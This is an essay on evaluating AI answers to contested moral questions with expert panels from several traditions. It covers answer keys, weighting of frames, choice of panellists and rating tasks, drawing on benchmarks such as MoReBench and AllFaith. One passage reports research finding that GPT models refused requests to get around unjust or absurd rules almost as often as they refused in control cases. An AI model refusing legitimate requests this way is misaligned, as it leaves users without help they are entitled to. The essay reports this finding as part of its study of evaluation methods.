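# Expert panels drawn from several moral traditions for evaluating AI answers to contested normative questions

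## Why ask experts from several moral traditions to judge AI answers?

A multi-tradition expert panel is a method for evaluating AI answers to moral questions. Evaluators recruit experts who each know one moral tradition well (such as Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, Confucian ethics or Catholic moral theology), ask them all to rate the same answers, and compare the ratings within and between traditions. The method suits contested normative questions, which are questions about what people ought to do or value that informed people answer differently because of their moral views, not only because they disagree about the facts. People now bring such questions to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

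Suppose a woman asks an LLM whether she should give up her career to care for her father, who can no longer live alone. The LLM replies that nobody can demand this of her, that the choice depends on how close she feels to him, and that paid carers would be a reasonable compromise. A utilitarian, who judges an action by its total effect on everyone's welfare, could object that the reply leaves out how the father would fare with paid carers, what her lost salary would cost the rest of the family, and who else depends on her work. A Kantian, who asks what people owe one another as persons, might not mind those omissions. She could object instead that the reply makes duty depend on affection and doesn't address whether the family would be using the daughter merely as a means to the father's comfort.

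A Confucian could think the reply's first clause is wrong. Qi (2015), in *Filial obligation in contemporary China*, explains that under *xiao*, or filial piety, adult children should do their utmost to serve their parents. *The Confucian Filial Obligation and Care For Aged Parents* adds that the duty comes with being someone's son or daughter, whether or not one chose to be.

All three experts might give the reply 3 out of 7, but the average wouldn't show that they object to different things. Fixing one fault could also make another worse. For example, adding a careful comparison of benefits and drawbacks would please the utilitarian, but the Confucian might object to treating a father's claims as something to be weighed against a salary.

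A panellist is one of these experts, and a frame is the tradition from which a panellist judges. The output is the text being judged. Its verdict is the conclusion it reaches (here, that paid carers are enough), and its reasoning quality is how well it identifies, explains and weighs the relevant considerations, whatever the verdict.

### No answer key, and three stand-ins for one

Evaluators can check an output on a mathematics benchmark against an answer key, but nobody has one for the daughter's question, and more facts would not supply it. Norman Daniels and Jane English, whose view the paper on Confucian filial obligation disputes, hold that adult children have no more obligation to support their parents than anyone else does, because children do not ask to be born. Christina Hoff Sommers replies, according to *Duties to Aging Parents*, that son and daughter are social roles that carry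 duties, and that people need those duties most where affection has failed. These philosophers could agree on every detail of the father's health and the daughter's salary and still disagree about what she should do.

Even someone who believes a contested question has one correct answer can't give evaluators an answer key that other informed people would accept. The lack of such a key doesn't mean that all answers are equally good or that moral truth doesn't exist. But it does mean that evaluators have to use a substitute, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

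One stand-in is the majority view of the public, or in practice of crowd-workers, people who label data online for pay. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of LLMs, note the common complaint that crowd-workers do not represent the people whom a system affects. Their own objection goes deeper. Different ways of combining judgements give different results, with no neutral way to choose among them, and the combined judgement can be inconsistent even when every individual is consistent. They draw here on work by Christian List and Philip Pettit, and the daughter's case can illustrate the problem. Say that she should give up her career only if she owes her father personal care and that duty outweighs her work:

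| | Does she owe him personal care? | Would such a duty outweigh her career? | Should she give up her career? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An LLM that matched the majority on all three questions would get a perfect score while contradicting itself. Better sampling of the public would not fix this. Another reason for caution about such ratings, which Lazar gives in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is that length and style often sway human raters when they simply pick the response they prefer.

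A single group of experts can avoid some of this by writing down what a good analysis should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and the five theories that the benchmark covers separately (Kantian, utilitarian, Aristotelian and two kinds of social-contract theory) are all Western. If nobody in such a group writes a criterion about filial duty, an output that ignores filial duty loses no marks.

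Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give some idea of how much one group can miss. They asked 11 LLMs to write criteria for the same scenarios as the philosophers. Across 100 of those scenarios, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers', though I would not rely heavily on the ratio.

GPT-5.4 helped to sort the points, but it was also one of the 11 competitors and received the most favourable count. A longer list of points is also not necessarily a better analysis. The other finding is harder to dismiss. By the paper's count, 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so one group's wording habits had affected the result.

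Having one group apply several moral theories is only a partial remedy. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), three graduate-level specialists in philosophy wrote deontological (duty-based), utilitarian and virtue-ethical checklists and used them to rate 80 cases. This design takes more considerations into account, but it cannot show whether utilitarians would accept the utilitarian checklist or agree with one another when using it.

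The remaining stand-in is the developer's own rules, which have the advantage of being explicit. But a test based on those rules cannot reveal flaws in them. Lazar and two co-authors built cases in which users ask for help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, along with control cases in which refusal would be right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. Lazar thinks the cause is probably OpenAI's model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. He infers this from differences between companies' models and has not tested it directly. If he is right, an evaluation based on the spec would have marked the misplaced refusals as correct.

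Any of these stand-ins can also become a training target. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that pushing models toward a single normative answer where legitimate values compete may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues found that the field mostly tests verdicts. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, all but one evaluated the verdicts that LLMs reach, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, and 10 tested whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds, regardless of whether it matched a reference answer.

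Snoswell and colleagues recommend instead that evaluators look at reasoning more than verdicts, and use reasonableness and consistency in place of ground truth. They base this standard on what people in a plural society expect of one another. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar cases, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Others can predict and cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it. An LLM that told the daughter to keep her job but told a son in the same position to go home would be inconsistent, unless it could point to a relevant difference between them.

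*MoReBench* includes a small test of whether raters can credit good reasoning for a conclusion they reject. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for an alternative conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, though a sample this small could miss a modest bias. This supports the idea that written criteria can be neutral between conclusions. Because an LLM applied the criteria, the result is weaker evidence about human panellists with moral commitments of their own.

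Consistency is also a fairly easy standard to meet, since an LLM could apply a bad rule to every case. Evaluations therefore have to rely mostly on reasonableness, and somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues describe their viewpoint as that of analytic moral philosophers and philosophically trained computer scientists, and they report that almost all the theoretical frameworks in the 69 papers they examined come from Western traditions. They want evaluations to draw on a range of theories of moral reasoning because they see no definitive way to choose among them. They do not propose a panel with a separate group of experts for each tradition, but it is a natural next step, because otherwise a single group would decide what is reasonable for everyone.

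### Matching people's values and reasoning from moral premises

Reasoning well is different from agreeing with people. In *Position*, a paper on what evaluations of AI moral reasoning leave out, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) formally define a "moral value problem" and a separate "moral norm problem".

The value problem is to predict what share of a population *π* would give each judgement *j* on a moral question *q*, written *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*). The norm problem is to produce a judgement *j* on *q* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of a normative theory *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. An LLM that solves one problem may fail at the other. It might predict exactly how many adults in Seoul would tell the daughter to go home, but be unable to construct a Kantian argument for any conclusion. It might also give a sound utilitarian argument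 for a judgement that most people in Seoul reject.

Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often measure which concerns an LLM treats as morally important, then report the result as a measure of its moral reasoning. Their example is the LLM Ethics Benchmark, whose developers define moral reasoning as including the application of principles but score it with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of which concerns people find morally important. A high score on the theory's care/harm dimension shows that an LLM treats harm as important. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all treat harm as important but reason about it in incompatible ways.

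A panel of experts is a tool for the norm problem because its members can judge whether the reasoning in an AI answer is sound by the standards of their tradition. Scholars of Confucian ethics, for example, can judge an answer by Confucian standards. But a few scholars are not a representative sample of the people who live in Confucian societies, so a survey is a better way to learn what those people think.

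One weakness of the formal definition is that it assumes a theory comes with principles from which one can derive a judgement, which fits utilitarianism better than some other traditions. *The Confucian Filial Duty to Care for Elderly Parents* (2008), for example, describes it as a vexed question whether the doctrine of filial care belongs to an ethic of duties or an ethic of virtues. Where experts dispute the form of a theory, nobody can mechanically check whether a judgement follows from it, which is a reason to consult experts, and more than one of them.

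Panellists can read the reasoning in an LLM's answer, but they cannot see whether that reasoning led the LLM to its verdict. Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in AI, distinguishes in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, between producing appropriate outputs and producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that had investigated whether an LLM's stated reasoning led to its verdict.

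### Two comparisons

Ratings are useful only if they are reliable and valid. They are reliable to the extent that comparable raters would rate the same outputs the same way, and valid if they measure what the evaluators claim to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. For example, pairs of experts on *MoReBench* agreed closely about whether an output met a given criterion, but Zhu and Lazar could still dispute whether the criteria captured good moral reasoning.

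Convergent validity is evidence that a rating measures what it is meant to measure, based on agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. For instance, panellists might score each output for reasoning quality and later rank the same outputs side by side. If both methods put the outputs in much the same order, that would support the scores.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a rating does not merely reflect something else, such as an answer's length, its style or a conclusion the rater likes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that earlier work on LLMs' moral preferences lacked this evidence, because changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the responses.

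The panel method compares ratings both within and between frames. Intra-frame agreement is how closely panellists of the same frame agree when they rate the same outputs. Inter-frame divergence is the systematic difference between the ratings from different frames, beyond the disagreement inside each. Suppose three Kantians rate an output 2, 2 and 3 out of 7, and three Confucians rate it 6, 5 and 6. The frames seem to diverge, though real data would need more panellists and a proper statistical test. If the Kantians instead give 1, 4 and 7 and the Confucians 2, 5 and 7, the averages still differ by about two-thirds of a point, but that gap is small compared with the disagreement within each frame. The evaluators would then have no good grounds for reporting a Kantian or a Confucian view of the output.

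Such disagreements are likely. Kim (2007), in *The Meaning of 'Filial Piety' and Ethics of Care*, writes about the Korean family and holds that filial piety has an oppressive meaning that nobody should overlook, even though it also expresses traditional virtues. A Confucian panellist who shared that concern might approve of telling the daughter that nobody can demand that she give up her career. Another, who believed *xiao* required her utmost service, might rate the same sentence as the worst in the reply. If only one of them were on the panel, the evaluators would record that scholar's position as the Confucian one.

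## Which traditions belong on the panel, and who can speak for them?

Before inviting anyone, the organisers of a panel have to decide where one frame ends and the next begins. That decision can change the result even if no panellist changes a rating. Suppose utilitarian, Kantian and Confucian panellists rate two replies to the daughter out of 7, and the organisers average the scores:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
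|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 3 |
| Kantian | 3 | 5 |
| Confucian | 4 | 6 |
| Average over three frames | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Average if utilitarianism counts as two frames | 4.75 | 4.25 |

Reply B wins if the three frames count equally. But act utilitarians judge each act by its own effects, while rule utilitarians judge it by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best effects. If the organisers treat these groups as two frames, and both still give reply A a 6 and reply B a 3, reply A wins.

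### Counting frames

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one isn't sure which moral theory is right, have faced the same difficulty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a principle called My Favourite Theory, under which a person should choose an option permitted by the theory she finds most credible. Someone who gives 40% credence to utilitarianism, 35% to Kantian ethics and 25% to Confucian ethics would act as a utilitarian. If she then divides her 40% equally between act and rule utilitarianism, Kantian ethics becomes her favourite, although she is as confident in utilitarianism as before. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object that the principle's verdict depends on how one counts theories.

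Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if the person is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it creates more theories. Even two act utilitarians hold different theories if one counts pleasure and the other counts satisfied preferences. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that a person's credence would then be spread so thinly that her favourite theory might be one she thinks almost certainly false. A panel that followed the same rule would need a seat for nearly every philosopher. Christian Tarsney instead proposes a variant that groups theories together as long as their contents allow them to be compared.

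Gustafsson and Torpman's rule depends only on what theories prescribe, which is another problem for a panel that rates reasoning, because two frames can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. For example, one can rewrite many duty-based theories as theories about producing the best outcome by treating a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself. The rewritten theory permits the same acts as the original, but supporters of the two would object to different sentences in the same reply.

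Kantian ethics and contractualism should have separate seats because they can judge an answer's reasoning differently. Suppose an LLM says that a daughter may keep her job and leave her father to paid carers. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A contractualist would therefore compare the father's complaint against a principle that lets children leave their parents to paid carers with the daughter's complaint against a principle that requires them to stay. A Kantian might start from the daughter's own duties, including being grateful to her parents and developing her talents. The two could agree that she may keep her job and still disagree about whether the LLM had explained why.

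Whether act and rule utilitarians need separate seats depends on the questions the panel will cover. The two groups may look for different things in an answer about a one-off choice that won't affect what people expect of each other. If the questions are about how a city should spend its health budget, they may look for much the same things, and one seat would be enough.

Separate seats don't have to mean separate votes. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a rule that weights each theory's assessment of an option by the person's credence in that theory. Choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, so the value of an option *a* is

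Σ *C*(*Tᵢ*) × *CWᵢ*(*a*),

where *C*(*Tᵢ*) is the credence in theory *i* and *CWᵢ*(*a*) is how choice-worthy *a* is according to it. Splitting a theory does no damage here. A credence of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.2, and if both halves assess the option alike, the sum stays the same.

Organisers can copy this by fixing a weight for utilitarianism as a whole before they divide it. In the example, act and rule utilitarians would each count for one sixth, and reply B would win again. Organisers cannot copy the credences, because no set of them would be acceptable within every frame. Weighting by number of adherents would give Kantian ethics almost no weight, and weighting by support in English-language philosophy departments would probably do the same to Confucian ethics.

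Giving each family of theories equal weight is simpler, but someone still has to define the families. Two of the five theories in *MoReBench*, for example, are kinds of social-contract theory. An equal average gives social-contract thinking 40% of the total if taken over the five theories and 25% if taken over four families, and neither weighting is neutral. Organisers who want a single average should fix the grouping before they see any ratings, then recalculate under another defensible grouping. If the ranking flips, it depends on how they grouped the theories, and they should not present it as the panel's judgement.

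### Which traditions qualify

A frame should have either a developed literature or an established way of teaching the tradition and correcting mistakes about it, so that panellists have something shared to check an output against. Otherwise, judgments of frame fidelity (how accurately an output states or applies the frame) would rest on one person's word. Requiring a literature in every case would exclude traditions that people pass on orally, including many Indigenous ones.

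A tradition should also have living adherents, because the panel evaluates answers for people who might reason this way today. This condition fits religions better than academic theories, because few people outside universities would call themselves contractualists. For such theories, it should be enough that philosophers still defend them in print.

Which traditions are relevant depends on the question. Care ethics, a feminist approach that starts from relationships of dependence, clearly bears on the daughter's case. Libertarianism bears more on whether the state should tax other people to pay for the father's carers. Political traditions like libertarianism and socialism can qualify for the panel when they have a worked-out account of what people owe each other. A political party usually can't qualify, because its positions also reflect coalitions and elections.

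These conditions let in views most organisers would want to keep out. White supremacists have a literature, living adherents and plenty to say about immigration. An organiser who excludes them only because their view is repugnant has no reply to another organiser who excludes Catholic moral theology or utilitarianism for the same reason.

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) considers the related question of which positions philosophers should explain to the public. One option he discusses is John Rawls's reasonable comprehensive doctrines, roughly those whose followers accept fair terms of cooperation with people who don't share them. Mintz-Woo prefers the positions that philosophers currently think could be correct, because philosophers know better what is philosophically respectable than what is socially respectable. His examples are deontology, consequentialism,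 virtue ethics and their derivatives. If a panel used this standard, philosophers alone would decide which traditions to include, and their usual list has no Confucian or Catholic position.

A narrower rule is to exclude a frame only if it denies people basic moral standing because of their race, sex or birth. This would exclude white supremacism and defences of untouchability, but not Hindu ethics as a whole. It would also allow Confucian ethics, which gives a father and daughter different duties but holds that both matter morally. The rule's weak point is the phrase "moral standing", because a hostile organiser could claim that any religion with a male priesthood denies it to women. The frame's own scholars should therefore be able to answer the charge before anyone decides whether to exclude it.

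The rule is still a moral judgement, but organisers can publish it before they list any frames and apply it even to the ones they like. They could also ask someone outside the team to apply the rule to short descriptions of the candidate frames with the names removed.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, warns in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book. He says this picture comes from scriptural religions, in effect Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Training AI on principles extracted from religions may therefore favour some traditions and distort others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. A panel could make the same mistake if its rating form let panellists record only missing or misapplied principles. A Hindu or Buddhist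 panellist should be able to mark an answer down for ignoring ritual, practice or a relationship.

David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University who builds tests of how AI treats religion, gives a technical reason why researchers have done less on Buddhism and Hinduism. *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026) reports that he finds tests easier to build for a tradition with a clear hierarchy of doctrine, and harder where a wide range of internal views makes it difficult to identify a single correct answer. He wants experts from those traditions to speak for themselves. A panel suits such traditions better than an answer key because it can record several Buddhist ratings without first deciding which one represents Buddhism.

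Traditions with firmer doctrine also have internal divisions. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) describes IslamTrust, a benchmark that scores models against consensus Sunni principles. The best model was only 66.5% aligned with those principles, some of which Shia Muslims might reject. A frame's label should be no broader than its panellists justify. If all the experts are Sunni, the organisers should label the results "Sunni" and not "Islamic". If Sunni and Shia scholars would look for different things in the outputs, they need separate seats, and the organisers should fix Islam's weight beforehand.

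### Believers, scholars and authorities

Someone can speak for a frame because she holds it, because she has mastered it without holding it, or because a community recognises her authority. These qualify her to certify different things:

| Panellist | Can certify | Cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the frame | Whether a person who reasons this way would find the output's reasons good | That other adherents share her reading |
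| Has mastered the frame without holding it | Whether the output states and applies the frame correctly, and which rival readings it omits | That the output would satisfy people who live by the frame |
| Has recognised authority in a community | Whether the output fits what the community officially teaches | That the teaching is well argued, or that members follow it |

The same person may qualify in more than one way, and her ratings could depend on the capacity in which she gives them. A Catholic theologian might judge that an output on contraception states Church teaching accurately, and also think that the teaching is mistaken. She needs to know which judgement the organisers want. Some traditions lack one of these kinds of panellist. For example, nobody holds an office with the authority to declare what Kantian ethics teaches.

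Companies that consult religious thinkers do not always make these distinctions public. Anthropic says it has met "scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists" from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it has not listed the traditions, according to Fortune. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, say, a Buddhist contribution came from a monk or a historian of Buddhism.

There is a good case for including people who hold the frame when other frames are also present, even though they may favour conclusions they already accept. Mintz-Woo distinguishes a "partisan", a philosopher who argues for her own position, from a "conduit", who sets out the range of positions in the field. He draws on Hegstad's work on policy commissions, where an expert may properly defend her own view if she expects the other members to represent different ones. A lone philosopher on a commission should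 act more as a conduit.

A Kantian may rate answers from a committed Kantian position if utilitarians and Confucians are also on the panel. If one person has to cover all of Buddhist ethics, a scholar who can describe its internal disagreements is a better choice than a partisan of one school. How many panellists each tradition needs is a separate, statistical question.

Recruiting people for their moral views has been tried on a small scale. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian psychology, recruited moral philosophers through the mailing lists of research centres and other organisations, deliberately including some that leaned utilitarian, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some that leaned against it, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre. This is a quick way to reach opposing camps, but an affiliation is weak evidence of what someone believes. Recruiters should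 also ask candidates which moral tradition they hold and check their published work.

### What moral experts are better at

Calling panellists experts could suggest that they are right about morality more often than other people. Mintz-Woo calls someone with that ability a strong moral expert. Such an expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct normative position, and reliably infers correct and important conclusions from it and the facts. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and reliably works out what follows from them, without knowing which is true. Both produce valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, but only the strong expert reliably produces sound ones, which also have true premises.

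Strong moral experts, people who are right about moral questions more often than others, may exist, but an evaluator has no reliable way to identify them. A panel drawn from several traditions also cannot consist entirely of strong experts, because its members hold theories that contradict one another. The panel needs only weak expertise, the ability to judge what follows from a theory. A utilitarian panellist can certify that a conclusion follows from utilitarianism without settling whether anyone should be a utilitarian.

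*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) uses a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but were more divided over whether they are also better at judging them. These results are evidence of what philosophers believe, and philosophers have an obvious interest in the answer.

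The philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not see themselves as ethics experts, apparently because they took an expert to be someone who knows right from wrong better than other people. They still broadly agreed that their background gave them skills the committee could use, which comes close to weak expertise.

Even weak experts can judge inconsistently. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented the same hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of the cases concerned a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. The order shifted the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of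 double effect, which holds that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than harm merely foreseen.

In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged participants to pause and consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question were no less affected than the rest.

Mintz-Woo thinks that such biases, if they apply at all, affect substantive judgements more than skill at drawing and checking inferences. He may be right, but a panellist who rates reasoning quality checks whether a conclusion follows and also makes substantive judgements, such as whether the output gave the father's interests enough weight. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of them, though in some cases slightly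 less than laypeople did. Each panellist should therefore see the outputs in a different random order. Otherwise an answer could score badly across the whole panel because of what came before it.

Organisers can't infer a panellist's conclusions from her frame, either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% towards consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism) and 37% towards virtue ethics. Respondents could favour more than one. About 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% opposed it.

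If largely the same people answered each question, these totals limit how well theory can predict verdicts. Even if everyone who opposed diverting the trolley was a deontologist, more than half of the deontologists must have given some other answer. Even if everyone who favoured pushing was a consequentialist, more than a quarter of the consequentialists did not favour it. Nobody in either group need have been inconsistent, since a deontologist who accepts double effect can divert the trolley and a rule utilitarian can refuse to push. Choosing panellists by their verdicts would therefore misrepresent their frames.

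The survey percentages are also poor weights for a panel. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the findings, the survey aimed to include all regular faculty in qualifying departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, but only English-publishing philosophers elsewhere. A Confucian scholar in Beijing who writes only in Chinese would have been ineligible.

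### The AllFaith benchmark

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) already brings together scholars from several traditions to evaluate LLMs. Its founding members are Baylor University (Baptist), Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish) (Deseret News, 2026). In May 2026, the consortium released the first studies from its AllFaith benchmark.

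*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLMs mention religion at all when people ask everyday ethical questions. The partner organisations contributed questions that did not mention religion but on which their traditions had something to offer. Jewish contributors, for instance, wrote about dress codes at work, whom to marry and the death of a loved one. Questions from real ChatGPT conversations brought the total to 343.

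A sample of 1,125 US adults then rated ten questions each on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). They did not rate any AI answers. The ratings were generally near 3, or "maybe". Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announces that most people expect religious perspectives, which is a stronger claim than those ratings support.

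Wingate and colleagues used an LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rather than a panel of religious scholars to rate the answers of 27 models. Any mention of religion earned full marks, and on average the models mentioned it in about 8% of answers. But the researchers had kept only the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did, so they chose these questions partly because models left religion out. The gap would be smaller across the full pool of questions.

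The paper also contradicts itself about where models omit religion most. According to its abstract, models invoke religion less readily on practical subjects, including grief, than on abstract questions about meaning or death. But its results section reports relatively high scores for grief, and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives 16% for grief compared with 5% for ethics. Until the team resolves this, the finding that religious references are rare overall is safer than the pattern across subjects.

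AllFaith also shows how traditions can end up with unequal weights that nobody chose. Of the 41 questions in the final set that did not come from ChatGPT conversations, 26 (63%) came from Latter-day Saint materials, seven from Baylor, five from Jewish contributors and three from Notre Dame. Latter-day Saint materials had supplied 60 of the 138 such questions in the original pool (43%), and choosing questions by mismatch increased that share.

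A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), used an explicit list of 14 religious and non-religious identities. For each of the 182 ordered pairs, the team told 20 LLMs that a lifelong member of one group felt drawn to the other, and asked for their thoughts. GPT-5.4 rated how encouraging each reply was, and the team checked a sample of its ratings against those of six people. On average, the LLMs favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The team declined to judge whether this was religious bias, partly because religions differ in how open they are to new members.

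Israelsen and colleagues left out Eastern Orthodox and historically Black Protestant churches to avoid tilting the comparison towards Christianity. They still had three entries under "Christian", plus Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses under "minority religions". If those two are classed as Christian, five of the 14 entries are Christian, compared with two for Islam and one each for Hinduism and Buddhism. The study's asymmetry score averages the gap between joining and leaving over all 14, so this classification affects it, just as splitting utilitarianism affected the ranking of the two replies. The team rightly checked whether the overall preferences persisted when it varied the set of religion pairs, and reports that they did.

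None of the four founding universities is Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh or Orthodox Christian, and all four are in the United States. No secular perspective was represented either. CEFE-AI says in its presentation slides that it wants a broader coalition for "coverage & legitimacy", and it invites other faiths to contribute questions.

New members would also need a say in how answers are scored. In one example from the slides, a long answer about happiness received the top score of 5, and the stated reason was its reference to Buddhism. The answer mentions Buddhism once, alongside Stoicism, in a passage about contentment. A Buddhist scholar might think that mention deserved no credit, but the scoring rule didn't allow for that judgment.

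## What exactly should panellists rate?

If the form's only question is "How good is this answer?", each panellist has to decide what "good" means. On the daughter's question, a Kantian might score how well the LLM argued, a Catholic whether the Church could accept its conclusion, and a Confucian whether it described *xiao* correctly. Their scores could differ even if they agreed on all three points.

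### Four rating tasks

Evaluators can avoid this by asking four separate questions, each with its own score from 1 to 7:

| Task | Sample item | Should frames diverge? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict acceptability | "Could someone who reasons well within your frame accept that the daughter may leave her father with paid carers?" | Yes, if the question is contested |
| Frame fidelity | "Does the output state and apply your frame accurately? If it doesn't use your frame, tick 'not applicable'." | No, because each frame's experts judge a different passage |
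| Reasoning quality | "Whatever you think of the conclusion, how well does the output find, explain and weigh the relevant considerations?" | On the weighing, but not on the logic |
| Fair treatment of rival frames | "Where the output decides against a frame, does it give that frame's best reasons and answer them?" | Not much |

If Confucians and utilitarians find every verdict equally acceptable, the questions probably aren't contested. But people can agree on a verdict and still disagree about the reasons for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares people's and LLMs' moral labels for an action separately from their reasons. When annotators judge an action wrong, they choose from ten principles, including harm, justice, gratitude and respectfulness.

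A panel could use a similar list, but it would need additions for each frame. A Confucian who thinks the daughter owes her father care simply because she is his daughter would find no item that quite fits. Gratitude comes close, but it makes the duty depend on what her father did for her.

Only Kantians should rate how accurately an output states Kantian ethics. If they give it an average of 6 and the Confucians give its account of Confucian ethics a 3, the output has explained Kantian ethics better, but the two groups haven't disagreed, because they rated different accounts. Agreement on this item should therefore be measured within each tradition. Two Confucians who give the same passage 2 and 6 may follow different readings of their tradition, or may have understood the item differently.

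Reasoning quality is the hardest item to interpret because it covers both whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether the output gave the father's claims enough weight. The panellist's frame affects the second judgment but shouldn't affect the first, so the form should have a separate score for each. If panellists with different frames still disagree widely about the logic, they may be marking down conclusions they dislike.

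Fair treatment requires more than mentioning many views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs two measures:

Coverage = (views in the output that people really hold) / (all the views that people really hold)

Validity = (views in the output that people really hold) / (all the views in the output)

Suppose the panel's frames support four positions on the daughter's question, and an output presents five, three of which match. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. An LLM can raise its coverage by listing as many positions as possible, but inventing positions lowers its validity. For both measures, someone must judge whether two statements express the same view, and each frame's own experts are the best people to judge this.

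Small changes in wording can turn this item into a question about the verdict. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that has an LLM estimate, from 1 to 5, whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view. The paper changes the instruction to ask whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. A balanced reply to the daughter might get low scores from everyone under the original wording and high scores under the new one.

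Approval is a poor measure of fairness for a similar reason. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective to a response may lower another group's approval of it. A Confucian may like a reply less once it includes the utilitarian case for paid carers, but that doesn't make the reply less fair to Confucians.

An answer may seem unfair only to the panellists whose moral framework it rejects. They may simply resent the conclusion, or they may have noticed a distortion that the others didn't know enough to see. The organisers should read their reasons before dismissing their scores.

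### Running the panel

The organisers first need questions whose answers differ between frames. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five LLMs, and in 79 of them all five gave the same majority verdict when they answered without extended reasoning. This suggests that a set of questions labelled as dilemmas can contain fewer disputed cases than the label implies, although agreement among LLMs doesn't prove that informed people agree. A quick check is to ask one expert from each frame, who won't sit on the panel, for a one-line verdict on every candidate question.

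A few questions on which those experts agree are worth keeping. If the frames diverge just as much on these, something other than moral theory is probably affecting the ratings.

A question can be difficult without being contested. *MoReBench* prompted an LLM to make scenarios harder by adding conflicting loyalties, time pressure and incomplete information. Such a case can leave panellists from every tradition unsure because nobody knows enough of the facts. The prompts also required each scenario to end in a choice between two options. Some traditions may reject both, so a panel can leave its questions open.

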